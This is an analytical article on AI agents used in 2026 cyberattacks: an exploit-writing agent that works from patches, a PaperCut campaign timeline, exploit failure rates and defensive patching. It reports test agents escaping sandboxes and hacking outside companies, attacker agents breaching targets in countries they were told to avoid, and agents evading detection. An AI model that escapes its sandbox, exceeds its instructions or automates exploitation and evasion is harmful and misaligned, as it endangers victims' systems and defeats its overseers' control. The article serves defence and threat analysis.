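But people had to find the flaws and write the exploits for all of these programs. Slammer could use only one flaw, so it could not infect a patched computer. An exploit kit can choose only from the exploits its makers have included. exploit_agent was built to read a patch it had never seen, work out the flaw and write an exploit for it, so its operators would not have to do that work for each new patch.

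The difference shows up in human time per vulnerability rather than per victim, because a successful worm already brings the time per victim close to zero. If a skilled person takes three days to turn a patch into a working exploit, that person can cover 80 patches in a year of 240 working days, and covering 800 would take ten people. An unattended system could go from 80 to 800 without more staff, provided that it worked and its operators could pay for the computing.

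Software had also done some of this before. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues presented a method that automatically produced exploits from patches for five Microsoft programs. In 2016, the American defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which seven computer systems found flaws in specially written programs and attacked each other's copies, with no human help during the final. So exploit_agent was not the first machine to find and exploit a flaw unaided.

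Brumley's method looked for an input check that the patch had added to a program, then calculated an input that would fail it. This works well if, for example, the old program accepted a number that was too large. It is much less suited to a plugin that lets strangers download a guest list, because the request itself may look normal.

In May, Google considered language models better suited than older tools to errors of that kind, and the published excerpt of exploit_agent's work on the Spectra plugin concerns the same sort of question. Reasoning about a patch therefore makes it possible to handle more kinds of flaw in ordinary software without an expert describing each kind beforehand. Google's claim is also limited to attackers using language models, so neither the worms nor the earlier research contradicts it. One excerpt can't establish how well exploit_agent reasoned.

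### Break-ins that no attacker intended

AI companies' own agents also broke into outside systems during testing in 2026. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems on separate occasions, and Otto mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked the development platform Hugging Face that summer. These break-ins were autonomous in the sense that the agents did something nobody had intended, whereas exploit_agent did what its operators had built it to do.

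### Reactions to the November finding

Craig Costello of Queensland University of Technology is the only expert from outside Google named in the articles by Matthews, Otto and Information Age. He accepted the finding, saying that the attacker had prepared the system to get from a patch to "an attempted break-in" with nobody steering each step. His description would be accurate whether or not the attempts succeeded, and even if a person had prepared the system or taken over afterwards.

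Costello thought AI would lower the cost of work that smaller criminal groups might previously have needed a specialist to do, but said that well-resourced states kept an "edge" in sophisticated, long-running operations against chosen targets. The two opinions are consistent, because exploit_agent suits an attacker who is willing to attack any vulnerable website.

Google's analysts emphasised different things. Vanderlee called the use of language models in real attacks a "critical inflection point for defenders" and said that agents now achieve objectives "in seconds and minutes". That timing refers to agents in general, and Google has published none for exploit_agent. Hultquist stressed that the methods were familiar. Both can be right, because using AI agents to carry out attacks can matter a great deal even if the break-ins look the same.

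Other statements from Google suggest that attackers still need people. According to Matthews, the company acknowledged that some AI-generated exploits didn't work, and it expects future tools to reduce "the need for human involvement", so it evidently thinks some need remains. Lazzaroni's conclusion that fully autonomous cyberattacks were not yet a reality is fair for a complete intrusion, but it doesn't refute Google's claim about the steps from patch to break-in.

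Nobody outside Google can yet check its claim that the attack was fully autonomous. The main complaint about Anthropic's 2025 report was also that outsiders couldn't check it. Google could answer the complaint more easily than Anthropic could, because it has the attackers' software. Without releasing the code to anyone who might use it, Google could let a few independent researchers examine a copy under controlled conditions and check whether the system ran exploits without waiting for approval.

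### What would settle priority

A timeline of one successful attack would help most. It would show when the patch came out, when exploit_agent finished the exploit and when it got in, along with any instructions an operator sent in between. Google could publish this without naming the victim or describing the exploit.

The date of the first successful attack matters more than the date of Google's report. In September, Google said it had not seen a fully autonomous pipeline used on real targets, but exploit_agent may already have been running where Google couldn't see it. If exploit_agent first broke into a website before late June, it came before JADEPUFFER. The dates on the server's files could help establish when the attacks began, but attackers can alter those dates, so logs from the victims would be better evidence.

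Google could also disclose whether exploit_agent itself started the scripts for exploring networks and installing webshells. If the agent did start them, JADEPUFFER's lead would shrink or disappear.

Anthropic could also say when GTG-50020's unattended agents first got into a company's website and whether they had written the exploit themselves. A date before exploit_agent's first success would probably disprove Google's claim to be first in the world, but not its claim about its own observations. Sysdig could publish the times of all JADEPUFFER's commands, so others could look for pauses in which a person might have stepped in.

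Even if all three companies answered fully, that would establish only the earliest known case, because a more careful group could have carried out a fully autonomous attack months earlier without any of them noticing.

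## What automation changed in speed, reach and detection

Google has also tried to measure whether attackers are exploiting more vulnerabilities. It counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August 2026, Otto reports, up from 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available. Its figures cover only the cases it tracks, and they may change as researchers discover older incidents.

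### More exploited vulnerabilities

The August figure also appears in Google Threat Intelligence Group's 30 September study of vulnerability trends, which covers disclosures and known attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. The figures below are from Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

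| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rated high-risk | 28 | 75 |

Markovic and Mascellino give 11 zero-days a month as the average for 2026, but Otto gives it as the average for the months before August. If the average includes August, the other seven months had only about nine each, little more than in 2025. Chance alone is unlikely to explain August's total. If zero-days appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, fewer than one month in a hundred would have 22 or more. However, they don't appear independently, because some attacks need two flaws at once. One month is also too short to establish a trend.

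The number of n-days changed more. Subtracting the zero-days from the totals leaves roughly 31 n-days in 2025 and 53 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase from two or three a month to six or seven. The number of exploited high-risk flaws per month quadrupled.

Google wrote only that "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on patches and published exploit code than to look for zero-days. That would fit exploit_agent's cycle, but the counts don't show how an attacker wrote an exploit. They don't measure speed either, although Otto cites the zero-day figures as a sign of speed.

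Part of the increase may have come from a larger number of known flaws. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. Defenders' own AI agents found some of these, so AI could have contributed to the increase even if no attacker had used it. For example, an AI agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

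Google called such cases an early indicator, not an established trend. In July, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck thought AI was still helping vulnerability research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). The 1% exploitation rate in that headline is low but higher than the 0.23% Google found for all vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The two companies may have counted differently, and Google warned that public records miss many of the flaws AI finds.

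### PaperCut: from an empty folder to 395 organisations

The campaign against PaperCut's customers is better evidence of how AI affects an attacker's speed, because investigators recovered the attacker's working files. On 27 August 2026, PaperCut released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers had already exploited. Together, the flaws let an attacker run commands on a print server without logging in. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company reproduced the problem and developed a fix with information from a university's security team.

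The attacker whom GreyNoise tracked, probably a Russian speaker, started four days after the disclosure, when defenders had already made working exploits with language models, and then moved quickly:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker sets up a workspace and downloads PaperCut's software from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | Comparison of the two versions and development of exploits |
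| 16:04 | The software asks the attacker for permission to continue |
| 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Control of that target's whole network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass attack begins |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in that GreyNoise recorded |

Like exploit_agent, this attacker worked backwards from a patch, but a person was involved. GreyNoise did not report what the 16:04 request covered. The attacker presumably answered it within five minutes, because the first version of the attack tool was ready by 16:09. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files that the security company found on the attacker's server, in a directory left open to the internet. In them, an AI assistant recorded that its user had interrupted a long scan, then listed changes that would make the next one faster.

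A few interventions like these took the attacker minutes. The longest known delay was the four days before the attacker started. Anyone who installed the patch during those days would have been safe from this campaign, but not from the attackers who had used the flaws earlier.

GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Of the victims, 204 were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base. Google's count of zero-days is a poor measure of reach, because the two PaperCut flaws would add only two to it however many organisations attackers used them to break into.

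GreyNoise reported that the attacker got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds once the mass attack began. AI probably contributed least to this part of the attack, because ordinary software can run a finished exploit against many computers at once, as the Slammer worm did in 2003. The attacker's tool could handle 200 targets at a time. AI mattered more in the preceding hours, when it helped to compare the versions, write the exploit and correct the tool. Blackpoint likewise concluded that AI mainly reduced the human effort and that the techniques were familiar.

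The attacker got much less from most victims than the total suggests. By GreyNoise's count, the attacker collected credentials from 280 victims and deeper system secrets from 147. They became domain administrator, which gives control of an entire Windows network, at only 12 organisations. This took between five and 144 minutes each time.

The attacker didn't follow up every break-in immediately and left some victims' networks untouched for days, so 12 out of 395 is not a success rate. Breaking in now took little effort, but something still limited the later work, possibly the time the attacker had for each victim. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to pass the access to other criminals or use it themselves, and nobody has reported a ransom demand from this campaign.

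The agents also broke into organizations in countries the attacker had told them to avoid. The 28 excluded countries included Russia, China and several former Soviet states. GreyNoise's table has 20 victims in excluded countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) lists Russia among the countries hit by mistake, but GreyNoise's table has no Russian victims.

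GreyNoise called this a case of "agents gone wild" but did not know why it had happened. A badly filtered list could have had the same result even if every agent followed its instructions. Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists, so somebody may have noticed the mistake. If the attacker excluded countries to avoid trouble with particular governments, even a few errors could cause that trouble.

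### PHP: hundreds of exploits, most of them useless

AI probably wrote the exploits for the PHP flaws patched on 21 October, and they mostly did not work. Less than two months earlier, defenders and an attacker had both used language models to exploit the PaperCut flaws successfully.

Testing probably explains much of the difference. The PaperCut attacker tried exploits against patched and unpatched servers, built a private laboratory with a vulnerable copy of the software, and used the errors from failed attempts to write the next version. Someone who asks a model for a PHP exploit and posts the answer online may never run it.

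The two sets of flaws also differed, and one may have been harder to exploit. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same people used the same models on both. The PHP episode is therefore weak evidence about the limits of language models. It is good evidence that the number of published exploits is a poor measure of the danger, because even if 299 out of 300 fail, attackers can still use the one that works.

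Even a working exploit often fails on real systems. Blackpoint recovered a file that sorted 291 failed PaperCut targets by cause:

- At 161, the attack ran but the expected output never appeared.
- At 60, the exploit worked but a later command to create an administrator account failed.
- At 56, the server did not accept a change to its settings.
- The other 14 timed out or had less common problems.

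The attacker's software used these categories to decide what to retry, and it could run for up to 100 rounds while keeping its successes, so the failures mattered little. The publishers of the PHP exploits apparently had no such check for failures, or didn't use it.

Failed exploits can also waste defenders' time. A security team that sees 300 exploits for its web servers has to find out whether any of them work, possibly while installing the patch.

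### Why unattended frameworks are noisy

The same persistence makes these systems easier to detect. According to Riley, Google attributes the "noisy forensic trail" of agent frameworks to unrestricted autonomous execution. A careful human intruder might make one login attempt and wait until the next day, while an agent that can act without approval may try every plausible method, repeat the ones that fail and move to the next machine before anyone checks whether the activity looks suspicious.

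Suppose a school's print server normally receives requests from staff computers during lessons. One night it receives 60 requests in two minutes from an unfamiliar address, then creates an administrator account and starts contacting other machines. This is unusual enough for ordinary monitoring software to raise an alarm, even if the school doesn't know that an AI agent is responsible. The school would still need to have that software and someone to respond to the alarm.

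In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker's tools left similar files in the same places on different victims' machines. The attacker ran the whole campaign from two internet addresses, one of which GreyNoise had been watching since early July because of earlier attacks on other companies' products. Defenders who find one of these files or addresses can search for it on many other networks. A human group that attacked each victim differently would give them less to search for.

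Agent frameworks also leave traces in the records they keep of their own work. The PaperCut attacker's assistant saved its completed work, current problems and next steps in dated files, which later gave Blackpoint an unusually full account of how the campaign had developed. The files were exposed because of a mistake in setting up the server, so attackers who use agents but secure their servers properly would reveal less.

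Matthews reports that Google expects its advantage in detecting these systems to shrink as the technology improves. Better agents should need fewer attempts, which would remove many of the failures defenders can now notice. Attackers can also tell an agent to work slowly, vary its methods and use more internet addresses. GreyNoise warned that its list of traces was incomplete because the PaperCut attacker kept making changes during the campaign. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had already used agents to rebuild malware until security products stopped detecting it.

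Avoiding detection still slows an attack. The PaperCut attacker took over a network at an American high school in seven minutes, which an agent that waits an hour between steps can't do. Criminals who attack many victims may accept being noticed by some if they can reach the rest before those install a patch. Spies want to remain inside a network, so they have more reason to accept the delay. Easily detected activity may therefore disappear sooner from espionage than from mass attacks.

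### Patching and automated defence

John Hultquist observed that most attackers are still using known flaws, only faster. If he is right, existing defences remain useful, but defenders have less time to apply them. In the PaperCut campaign, a Cloudflare web application firewall (a filter that blocks suspicious requests) stopped the attacker at least once. One of the attacker's routes to control of a network depended on flaws from 2021 that the victim had not patched. Another depended on the print server having administrator rights over the whole network, which an organisation can often avoid.

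Installing every patch immediately is hard. With 10,740 new vulnerabilities disclosed in August, even an organisation that uses only a small fraction of the affected software may have hundreds to consider. Only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had a known attack by the end of August. At that rate, attackers would go on to use about 25 of August's vulnerabilities, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Systems that anyone can reach from the internet are a sensible place to start, because an attacker can try an exploit on them without first getting into the network.

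Patches released quickly can also need replacing. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Replaces Emergency Patches With Fixes for Two Actively Exploited Flaws* (2026) reports that PaperCut later issued maintenance updates to replace its emergency patches. Customers who had already installed the emergency patches then had another update to install. For a hospital or a small school, each update may mean testing whether other programs still work and finding a time when nobody needs the system.

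PaperCut also advised customers to take their servers off the public internet immediately, even if they had seen nothing suspicious. Unlike a patch, this can protect against flaws that the software's maker hasn't found yet. It often causes little disruption, because most organisations have little need for strangers to reach their print server. A public website has to accept visitors, so the kind of website exploit_agent was built to attack depends more on quick updates.

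A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. In September, Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer at Google's Mandiant unit, said of zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler products, "Patching alone may not eradicate the threat actor from your environment," as quoted by Mascellino. He advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before updating. If AI shortens the time between a disclosure and the first attacks, more organisations will have to make this check even when they patch within days.

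Hultquist told Matthews that security teams would need more automated defences to keep up. The high school case supports this, since few schools have anyone who could investigate an alarm and disconnect a server within seven minutes. Software could do it in seconds, but it would sometimes disconnect a healthy server, so somebody has to decide which systems it may shut down without human approval. That decision is harder for a hospital's patient records than for a print server.

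Automated response was less urgent for the many PaperCut victims whose networks the attacker left alone for days. Someone who read the alarm the next morning could still have changed the passwords and removed the attacker's access before the attack resumed. GreyNoise and its partners notified victims around the clock during the campaign, presumably because a warning could still help.

Google sells automated defences of this kind, and GreyNoise and Blackpoint also sell security services. The PaperCut timeline supports the case for faster detection and response, but it does not show that Google's product, or anyone else's AI, would have stopped the campaign. The only product GreyNoise credits with defeating the attacker is Cloudflare's firewall.
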